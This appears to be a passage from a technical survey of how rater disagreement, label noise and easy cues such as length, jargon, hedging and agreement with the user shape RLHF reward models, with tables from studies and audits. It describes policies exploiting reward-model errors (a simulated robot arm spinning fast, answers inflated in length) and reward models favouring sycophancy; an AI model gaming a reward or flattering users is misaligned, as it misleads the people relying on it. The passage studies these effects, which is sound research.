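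Averaging out raters' individual preferences favours superficial cues only when the substantive features raters agree on are missing from the comparison or the reward model can't detect them. Developers may create the first condition themselves. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious errors before asking experts to compare the rest, which makes the remaining choices depend more on taste. Better language models could have a similar effect, because raters have less to agree about when both answers are correct.

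Raters also differ on whether they like length, contrary to the example's premise. Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in both of their datasets. If a quarter of the raters in each camp disliked length as much as the others liked it, its weight in the balanced example would fall from 0.21 to 0.11. A cue can survive averaging without universal support, but its remaining weight roughly reflects the difference between the shares of raters who like and dislike it.

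Some of what remains may be a real preference for fuller answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that features such as length are partly informative about quality, and that preference data alone can't fully settle which features are spurious. In the 80% example, it is reasonable for a reward model that can't check accuracy to favor longer responses, but this stops working once a policy learns to add words without adding accuracy.

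Removing one cue can also leave others in place. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a language model against an existing reward model. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Balancing a cue in the data also has a limit, according to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026). Its method makes the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses zero. This prevents the model from learning a style preference directly, but it can still learn one through correlated features.

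The least realistic premise is that depth has the same weight for all prompts. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so a large one can learn to reward depth in an answer to a physics student and penalize it in an answer to a child. Suppose 75% of raters want depth on one kind of prompt and 25% want it on another. Across all prompts these preferences cancel out, so a model with one fixed weight gives depth a weight of zero. A model whose weights can vary with the prompt gives it +0.79 on the first kind and −0.79 on the second, compared with 0.25 for length on both.

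The prompt only has to shift the split beyond 57 to 43 for depth to matter more than length. How often it does depends partly on who the raters are. People who label answers to their own questions may reveal their tastes in how they ask. Contractors usually judge answers to someone else's question, so the prompt reveals little about their own taste, although it may show what the person asking wanted. When two contractors read the same prompt and still want different things, a model cannot infer which of them gave the label, however flexible it is.

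### Common cues and easily learned cues

Reward models may also rely on length because it is a simple pattern, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This explanation doesn't depend on averaging. The word "shortcut" often covers both explanations. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use it for features such as verbosity and agreeable tone that correlate with labels in the training data without reflecting what the developer wants. By that definition, a shortcut could be a cue that raters share or one that a network learns early.

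Moya and colleagues cite research on classification in which gradient descent fits easy features early and then learns harder ones more slowly, an effect called gradient starvation. The Bradley–Terry loss contains a similar mechanism, because a label produces a smaller gradient once the model predicts it confidently. If the model has used length to reach a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response, and that response was also more accurate, the gradient on the weight for accuracy is about a quarter of what it would have been at a margin of zero. Moya and colleagues caution that the existing theory concerns models that classify single examples and doesn't extend directly to pairwise comparisons.

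Whether raters share a preference for a feature and whether a network can easily detect it are separate questions, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters like it | Length: learned early and kept | Factual accuracy: survives averaging, but learned late or poorly |
| Raters are evenly split | Emojis: easy to see, but the labels cancel | Technical depth: the labels cancel |

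The two mechanisms need different remedies. Recording which rater gave each label would let a model learn the opposing weights that cancel in pooled data, but it wouldn't make accuracy easier to detect. Longer training or a more capable network might help with accuracy, and more labels from the same mix of raters could help a network learn a rare or subtle feature, but none of these would restore preferences that cancel in the pooled labels.

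Length is widely liked and easy to measure, so a reward model could favour it for either reason. Training the same model only on labels from raters who share the same tastes would help to separate the two reasons. Opposing tastes couldn't cancel out in those labels, so if the model still gave length more weight than those raters do, the cause would have to be something other than cancellation, such as the difficulty of judging accuracy.

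## Experiments that vary noise and agreement

In theory, random label noise shrinks a reward model's margins but preserves its ranking, while opposing tastes among raters can leave a feature with no effect on the scores. Real reward models have limited data and complicated representations, so neither prediction is certain to hold. Noise is easier to test because a researcher can swap some labels in an existing dataset and retrain. Testing the effect of taste requires knowing who gave each label, which most preference datasets don't record.

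### Flipping labels at random

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels in a random share of the pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They report that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, but their results at 30% are less favourable. The table gives each model's accuracy on evaluation pairs as a percentage of its peak.

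| Starting model | Anthropic helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves 66.5%, a modest loss. Keeping 78.9% leaves about 55%, so the model has lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The chat version of Llama 2 did much better on the Anthropic data than the base version, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it may have learned from the original labels before Shen and colleagues flipped any.

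Accuracy can stay high despite this much noise because it depends only on which response scores higher. If raters split 84 to 16 on a pair, flipping 30% of labels cuts the margin from 1.66 to 0.56 by the shrinkage formula, but the response most raters chose still scores higher. Shen and colleagues observed margins shrink as they flipped more labels. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and models trained on different datasets became hard to tell apart.

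The noise also makes preferences harder to learn. Flipping 30% of labels leaves the majority with 40% of its former lead, so a model needs at least six times as many labels to identify the majority with the same reliability. Large datasets may have enough extra labels to compensate. Most models reached 95% of their full accuracy on the Anthropic data with 10% to 25% of the pairs, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half. Extra data can't fully explain robustness to noise, though, because three of the four models were less robust on the Anthropic dataset than on the other three datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that its labels were already noisier.

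They also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. Accuracy on its ordinary chat and safety questions changed little until they flipped 40% of the labels. On the harder chat and reasoning questions, most of the models did so poorly even without flipped labels that noise made no visible difference. The evidence of robustness therefore comes mainly from easy comparisons, and there is little of it for close ones.

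Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, even improved, falling from 0.183 to 0.086 on RewardBench when 30% of UltraFeedback's labels were wrong. The noise made the model less overconfident on the benchmark. But a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has no calibration error, so a lower figure doesn't prove that the data is better.

### Choosing pairs by agreement

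Flipping labels adds errors deliberately, but low agreement in a real dataset may come from pairs on which neither response is clearly better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested the effect of such pairs with OpenAI's summarisation data, using only comparisons that more than one person had judged. In one pair, two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States received 11 votes each, while the votes on another pair, about a relationship with a married man, split 22 to 0.

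The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a range of agreement levels like that of the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then tested all four models on 1,267 random pairs. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. Part of the reason is that the test pairs also had a range of agreement levels.

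The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries to find out which qualities the models had learned. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the scores and the ratings put the summaries in the same order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
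| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The choice of pairs seems to have affected more than overall accuracy. High-agreement pairs produced the best model of factual consistency, while pairs with a range of agreement levels produced the best models of coherence and relevance. The paper warns that high-agreement pairs may teach superficial features, but its result for factual consistency doesn't fit that warning well.

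Chance may also explain much of the differences. According to the paper, the random sample had much the same distribution of agreement as the set chosen to cover a range, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, respectively. If results from two similar training sets can differ that much, the gap between high and mixed agreement is weak evidence about the effect of agreement. The poor result for low-agreement pairs is more convincing because it appears in every column. It is also unsurprising, since a label on an 11-to-11 pair is little better than random.

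Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about mixed data. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and ranked the pairs by the size of the margin it gave them. They then trained new reward models on only the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest margins, and used each model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the responses human raters had chosen. The table shows how often GPT-4 favoured the policy's answers, using the best result for each method.

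| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% |

Each figure is based on 512 answers, so it is uncertain by three or four points either way. Choosing the best of several subsets also somewhat inflates the results in the last two columns. The gains for the two larger models are still too big to dismiss.

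Despite these gains, filtering hardly changed how often Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 reward models picked the response people had chosen in held-out comparisons. It did raise what the researchers call calibrated accuracy, the average probability a model gives to the chosen response, so the models had mainly become more confident. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues flipped labels, confidence fell much faster than accuracy.

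Larger margins could explain some of the policies' improvement, because they have the same effect as optimising harder. To separate this effect from any real improvement in the reward, an experiment would have to rescale the scores so that every reward model had the same typical margin. Without that check, the win rates don't show that the models had learned anything false from the discarded pairs.

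Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for filtering. They compare the usual loss, which treats each label as certain, with an ideal loss that weights each response by the true probability that raters prefer it. The two losses differ least when raters strongly favour one response. But the derivation assumes that the label always matches the majority. If raters instead choose each response with its true probability, the usual loss equals the ideal loss on average. Pairs with strong agreement then give more precise estimates, but the noise in other labels averages out as the dataset grows and doesn't bias the result.

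The two studies therefore conflict less than a reader would expect from their titles. One selected 2,000 pairs by the votes of several raters and measured accuracy, while the other selected tens of thousands of pairs by a model's margins and evaluated the trained policy. Neither found that the most one-sided pairs were always best. For the two larger models, Lin and colleagues got their best results by keeping 50% or 60% of the data, and they suspect that stricter filtering leaves a preference that is too simple.

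### Labels that a model rejects

Another approach keeps the doubtful pairs but changes their labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the models' margins, meaning the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. The average was close to zero for a pair of clarifying questions about someone's running routine, and strongly positive for a refusal to give out a singer's home address. It was negative for about 25% of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these labels may be wrong.

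Wang and colleagues then ranked the data by this average, split it into tenths, and trained separate reward models on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other tenths produced models that worked well, although the top tenth was not the best. When they flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, models trained on those pairs improved considerably.

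Even a perfect reward model would reject 25% to 37% of the labels if raters in this dataset agree with each other about as often as they did with Anthropic's researchers (63%). The ensemble's 25% could therefore occur even if no rater made a mistake, so it isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The ten models had also trained on these labels, which should have lowered the share they rejected.

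Suppose that 80% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and 20% always prefer the longer one. The ensemble learns to favour short answers, so every label from the minority gets a negative margin. A new model trained only on the minority's labels favours long answers and matches 20% of held-out labels. If those labels are flipped before training, the model matches 80%. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, but in this example no rater chose the wrong response, and flipping the labels erased the minority's preference.

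Their check against GPT-4 has the same limitation. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. This is good evidence that the low-margin labels are unusual. But if GPT-4 tends to choose what most raters would choose, it will disagree with a sincere minority opinion as often as with a mistake. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question 12 times and found that it answered more consistently on pairs with larger margins. That measures only GPT-4's consistency, and it could give the same answer 12 times on a question that divides people evenly.

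One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the suspect labels contain more than random error. On the original validation set, reward models trained on the unchanged labels outperformed those trained on flipped or softened labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, but a model can't predict random errors in labels it has never seen. If leaving the labels unchanged helps a model predict new choices, either some of the suspect labels follow a pattern that recurs across the dataset, or the corrections introduced new errors. The pattern could be a taste that some raters share or a mistake that many of them make.

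The pattern could also come from merging helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Raters may mark a refusal as worse when judging helpfulness but better when judging harmlessness, so the model's prediction may contradict a label even when the rater followed the instructions.

Changing the labels may still be worthwhile. Policies trained with the corrected reward models were more stable, and GPT-4 judged them clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. A developer who wants to satisfy the majority could use the method for these benefits alone, even though it doesn't measure how much of their data is wrong. Lin and colleagues' definition doesn't require knowing this either. They rank pairs by the size of the margin, regardless of its direction, so they would keep a label that strongly conflicts with the model's scores, while Wang and colleagues would flip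 it.

### Noise combined with distracting features

If low agreement makes reward models rely on easy cues, noise should do more damage when such cues are available. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Each task had a known true reward, so they could check the trained policy as well as the reward model's predictions. A computer program acted as the rater by comparing recordings of the robot's behaviour.

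Reward models failed in this setting even with perfect labels. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, a reward model trained on about 52,000 comparisons ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on its scores reached the target in only 10% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%. The first policy had learned to spin the arm as fast as possible, because fast movement and success were slightly correlated in the training data. When the researchers removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speed, the policy improved greatly.

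Tien and colleagues then tried four kinds of imperfect rater. One made random mistakes on 10% of pairs. Another followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it made most of its mistakes on close comparisons. A third gave slightly more weight to later parts of a recording, and the last skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies did much worse. With the Bradley–Terry rater, fewer than 3% of labels were wrong and test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, yet the policy still did worse.

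In a task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, noise and irrelevant inputs together caused a large drop in performance. Tien and colleagues also measured how much the situations each policy encountered differed from those in the reward model's training data, with higher numbers meaning a greater difference.

| Inputs to the reward model | Perfect labels | Bradley–Terry rater |
|---|---|---|
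| With irrelevant inputs | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Without irrelevant inputs | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Noise increased the distance by 8.5 when the irrelevant inputs were present and by about 1 when they weren't. But in the arm task with the largest dataset, the distance was slightly smaller for the policy trained on noisy labels than for the one trained on perfect labels.

The theory for large datasets doesn't predict this result. The simulated rater chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so with unlimited data its errors shouldn't bias the scores. In a limited dataset, noise leaves errors in the weights of irrelevant features, and a policy can exploit any errors that raise its score. More irrelevant features would give it more errors to exploit. If this explanation is right, more data should help, but performance appeared to get worse when Tien and colleagues increased the amount of noisy data,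 and they don't establish why.

The reward models in these experiments were also small networks trained from scratch on lists of measurements. Reward models for chatbots start from a trained language model, which already represents a great deal about text, and developers usually limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. The experiments show that noise can make a reward model rely more on irrelevant features without reducing its test accuracy, but they can't show how often this happens with chatbots.

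Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, report that a little label noise can improve a reward model's accuracy. Their model assesses each response in writing against a list of criteria, then scores it. During training, it receives a reward when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected response's average over several attempts. They compared it on RewardBench with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. When they flipped 10% to 20% of the labels, their model's peak accuracy rose, while the Bradley–Terry model's fell steadily.

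Jian and colleagues suggest that clean labels let their model settle early on superficial patterns, and that mild noise disrupts these shortcuts. They didn't measure reliance on any particular cue in this experiment, so this explanation is a guess. Peak accuracy can also overstate performance, because it takes the best point in each training run, and a run that fluctuates more has more chances to reach a high value. Elsewhere in the paper they use RMBench, a benchmark that includes variations in style. Repeating the noise experiment on it would better test whether flipping labels reduces reliance on style.

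Jian and colleagues' result with half the labels flipped needs a different explanation, because at that rate the labels contain no information about which response is better. The Bradley–Terry model fell to chance, while theirs dropped at first and then recovered, which it can't have done by learning from the labels. They credit part of the recovery to ranking ability from an earlier training stage. The language model they started from already scored 78% on RewardBench before any of this training, compared with 84% afterwards. Bad labels do less harm to a model that can already judge responses than to one that has to learn scoring from them.

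Some evidence suggests that Bradley–Terry models can also benefit from less certain labels. Wang and colleagues trained one on the tenth of the Anthropic data with the largest margins. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose, which they interpret as a sign that it had learned surface patterns. The model improved when they used label smoothing, which sets the target preference for the chosen response to, for example, 90% instead of 100%. Averaged over many examples, smoothing at 10% gives the same loss as flipping 10% of labels at random, but it doesn't add errors to individual pairs.

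The difference between softening labels and flipping them could reconcile the findings. Softer labels stop a model from becoming extremely confident on easy pairs, which may keep it from relying entirely on whatever feature separates the two responses. Flipped labels have the same average effect but also add false examples, which do more harm when data is limited or irrelevant features are plentiful. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing flips and smoothing on the same reward model while measuring how much it relies on a known cue.

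### Random error and opposing tastes

When researchers flip preference labels at random, the flips don't depend on the rater or the content of the responses. There is still a single preference to recover, and researchers can test the reward model against the original labels. If raters have opposing tastes, they may have no shared preference on the feature that matters most to them.

In the earlier example of length and technical depth, two camps of raters have opposite tastes in depth. Suppose instead that every rater likes depth as much as the first camp does, and a researcher flips 43% of the labels at random. Agreement is about 51% in both cases, but the reward model learns something very different in each.

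| | Everyone likes depth, 43% of labels flipped | Two opposing camps, no flips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters' labels | 51% | 51% |
| Labels the reward model predicts correctly | 55% | 55% |
| Fitted weight on depth | 0.21 | 0 |
| Fitted weight on length | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A developer who saw only agreement and accuracy couldn't tell these datasets apart. The reward model trained on the first still gives depth seven times the weight of length, and it predicts 87% of the unflipped labels correctly. The model trained on the second has learned only to favour length, and no cleaner set of labels exists on which it would do better.

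The robustness that Shen and colleagues found therefore doesn't extend to disagreement over taste. To test that, a researcher could assign the labels in a dataset to simulated raters and reverse one preference for a fixed group. For example, that group might prefer shallower responses while the others prefer deeper ones, with everyone keeping the same mild preference for length. The researcher could then vary the size of the group and measure how the weights on depth and length change. Selecting pairs with low agreement wouldn't test this, because an 11-to-11 vote could come from 22 unsure people or from two groups of 11 with firm and opposite preferences.

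## Audits of what trained reward models reward

Researchers audit trained reward models by measuring which features of a response raise the score. This shows what the models have learned, whereas experiments with altered labels show what a model can learn. Audits don't vary how far raters agree, so they can't directly test whether disagreement pushes a model towards easy cues. They do show how heavily a model relies on a cue, whether raters favoured that cue as much as the model does, and how optimising for the scores changes a policy.

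### Length in the reward models of 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on three datasets and measured how closely the scores tracked response length. In WebGPT, human raters chose between answers. In Stack, a set of answers to technical questions, the answer with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. RLCD uses no raters. Instead, a language model writes two replies under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to one, and the instructions determine which reply is labeled as better.

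| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Raters | Upvotes | Automatic |
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after length balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after length balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Policy's average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
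| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every length difference. The correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, lower than the rule's.

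Despite this result, another of their experiments suggests that the model could learn more than length from the WebGPT labels. They added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question is labeled better than a chosen answer to a different question. Accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%, and the correlation with length fell to 0.35. So the model could predict raters' choices just as well without following length so closely.

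To see how the reliance on length arises, Singhal and colleagues followed each pair through training and averaged the model's margin in favour of the chosen response over every pass through the data except the first. Most averages were close to zero, so the model never learned to predict those labels with any confidence. The share of pairs in which raters had chosen the longer response rose steadily with the average margin. Raters had usually chosen the longer response in pairs the model got confidently right, and had usually rejected it in pairs the model got confidently wrong.

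Conflicting labels on similar pairs and quality differences that the model can't detect would both produce margins near zero. The analysis doesn't separate these explanations, but it fits the idea that the model relies more on length when little else in the labels is easy to learn.

The policies trained on these scores wrote longer answers in all three settings. To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the gain within bands was 0.02 out of a total of 0.82, or 2%, but this figure is based on limited data because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers penalised the policy more heavily for moving away from its starting point, the within-band share rose to 15%.

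They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the answers to 500 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points, too wide to distinguish the two. The learned reward seems to have added little beyond length that these judges valued.

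But the judges weren't simply choosing the longer answer. The length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, not many more than the starting model's 100. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model led the policy towards more descriptive writing.

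### Length reliance without raters

No raters compared the responses in RLCD, so it serves as a control for the effect of human disagreement. The reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as on WebGPT, which shows that a reward model can rely on length even without low agreement among raters. The labels did contain a length cue, since the longer response won more often in RLCD than in either of the other datasets.

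Balancing removed the correlation from the WebGPT and Stack models but not from the RLCD model. The linear theory of shared cues predicts that it should vanish in all three. When margins are small, the formula for the fitted weights implies that, over the training pairs,

average of (margin × length difference) = 2 × average length difference,

where both differences are the chosen response minus the rejected one. Balancing makes the right-hand side zero. The RLCD model's correlation of 0.62 must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. Singhal and colleagues measured it on newly generated responses instead of the training pairs, so one possibility is that features typical of deliberately unhelpful replies are also common in short ordinary ones.

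### Agreement and assertiveness in the labels

To study cues less obvious than length, researchers first have to code the responses for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) did this for the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, describing each pair by 23 interpretable features and fitting a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from them. Other things being equal, raters tended to choose the response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They also tended to choose the more truthful response.

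The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. If Anthropic's raters agree with each other as often as they agreed with its researchers (63%), no model could predict more than 75%. A short list of features therefore captures most of what any model could predict about these choices.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found a similar preference for assertiveness among annotators who judged outputs generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which outputs contained errors, producing label noise that runs in one direction. The paper offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a policy's output more assertive.

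Both papers date from 2023, and a larger measurement suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade responses to users' claims on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and compared the chosen and rejected responses in three datasets of human preferences.

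| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Chosen response less agreeable | More agreeable response's share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right. In the Anthropic data, raters chose the more agreeable response 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points more often when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. Chatbot Arena's visitors, by contrast, favoured the more agreeable response to these claims by 23.4 points, a larger margin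 than for valid factual claims.

These gaps are compatible with the earlier regression. The regression held other features constant, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared responses that may also have differed in length or accuracy. They warn that a dataset full of valid claims may favour agreement for good reasons and still train a model to reward agreement in general. A reward model that gave agreement one fixed weight would reward it too much when responding to the invalid moral claims in the Anthropic data.

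Reward models can learn to favour sycophancy, like length, without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices that Gemma, a language model, made under the guidance of a written constitution. The reward model's coefficient for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. This is weaker evidence than RLCD provides, because Gemma may have picked up human preferences from its own training. The paper's remedy was to prohibit positive coefficients for undesirable behaviours.

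### Separating a cue from quality

A regression controls only for measured features, so the weight on length can include the effect of an unmeasured quality such as completeness.

A cue's correlation with the labels also doesn't establish that a trained model uses the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show this with classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is much more common in contradictions (odds ratio 2.86). They test whether a classifier depends on such a cue by editing it out while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changes. BERT depended on nine of ten candidate cues, whereas RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same data, depended on six.

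*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models favor cues such as length or jargon. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen one cue, then rewrites the result to weaken it. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, so that both carry any habits of the rewriter. If the reward model prefers the version with the stronger cue, the cue should be the reason.

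Changing only one feature of a response is difficult. In one example, a lengthened response about exercise also advises people to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who prefers that version might value the advice more than the extra words.

Researchers can also intervene inside the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take the list of numbers with which the model represents each response just before scoring it. They average this list over verbose correct answers and over concise correct ones, and treat the difference between the averages as the direction that stands for length. With h as the representation and p as that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

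h − (p · h)p,

which removes everything the representation contains along p. If the scores then stop following length, the model had been using that direction. But the direction may also carry useful information, which the edit removes too.

### Copying raters or exaggerating them

When a reward model favours a cue, the labels are the problem unless it favours the cue more strongly than its raters did, in which case the training is partly at fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, on 100 edited pairs for each of five cues. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

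The reward models and human raters largely agreed about lists. In the training data, a response with a list was preferred to one without 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the reward models contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of cases.

For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, the reward models contradicted the majority on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over all five cues, the correlation between the cue and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because they show that people, on average, slightly disliked the edits that the model rewarded.

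Comparing how often raters and a reward model choose responses with a particular cue can be misleading, because the model always picks the response with the higher score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the response with a list in every pair. A perfectly fitted reward model scores that response 0.41 higher, which is the log-odds of 60%, and picks it every time. The majority of three raters picks it about 65% of the time, so the model seems to exaggerate the preference by 35 points, although its predicted probability is exactly right. A fairer test would compare the reward margin with the log-odds of raters' choices.

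This artefact can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, though. A model that always chose the response most people prefer would disagree with a panel of three on at most half of the pairs on average. A higher rate means that the model often favours the less popular response, but with 100 pairs per cue, a rate only slightly above 50% could be due to chance.

The training labels suggest a possible explanation. In pairs where only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany expertise in ordinary responses, so the model could learn to reward it even if no rater likes it. Edited pairs remove that correlation. If this explanation is right, the model isn't exaggerating the raters' preference for jargon, since they may never have had one.

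For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but the models' choices differed from people's on many pairs. Similar overall rates therefore don't prove that a model has learned to match its raters.

The choice of test pairs can also make reward models seem to exaggerate raters' preferences. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built a test set from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice. Five reward models predicted between 20% and 51% of these choices, 33% on average. But if 60% of raters prefer the more polished response in every pair, a model that always predicts the majority preference would score zero on a test set made up of the other 40% of votes. The low scores show that the models favour style, but not that they favour it more than voters do, because the test set leaves out the votes that agreed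 with style.

Testing both kinds of pair avoids this problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) split RewardBench by whether the better response was longer or shorter. FsfairX, a reward model, chose the better response in 95.1% of pairs where it was longer and 77.9% where it was shorter. GRM, a smaller model, scored 89.9% and 89.3%, so dependence on length can vary greatly between models.

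### Biases in current reward models

Reward models' preference for longer answers has weakened since 2023 and has reversed in some models. Fein and colleagues audited five reward models. Four were newer, three from the Skywork series and one from AllenAI, and most of these were near the top of a public ranking. The fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network. For each school maths question, they compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, and with a verbose correct one of about 480 words. The older model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was the verbose one.

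Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such selection can overcorrect.

The reversal depends on how they measured it. On ordinary responses from the benchmark RewardBench2, scores from one of the Skywork models still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. A model can penalise padding in a maths solution and still give higher scores to longer answers in general, some of which probably are better. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts, the absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across the five models. The comparable figures from Singhal and colleagues were 0.55 to 0.72. The two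 studies used different prompts and policies, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

Reward models still penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. Human annotators also prefer assertive outputs, but the audit includes no human judgements of the same answers, so it doesn't show whether the models exaggerate that preference.

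To test for sycophancy, they took multiple-choice questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added the user's own suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Rejected a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 40% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 16% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion | 58% | 0.4% |
| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Llama | 31% | 11% |
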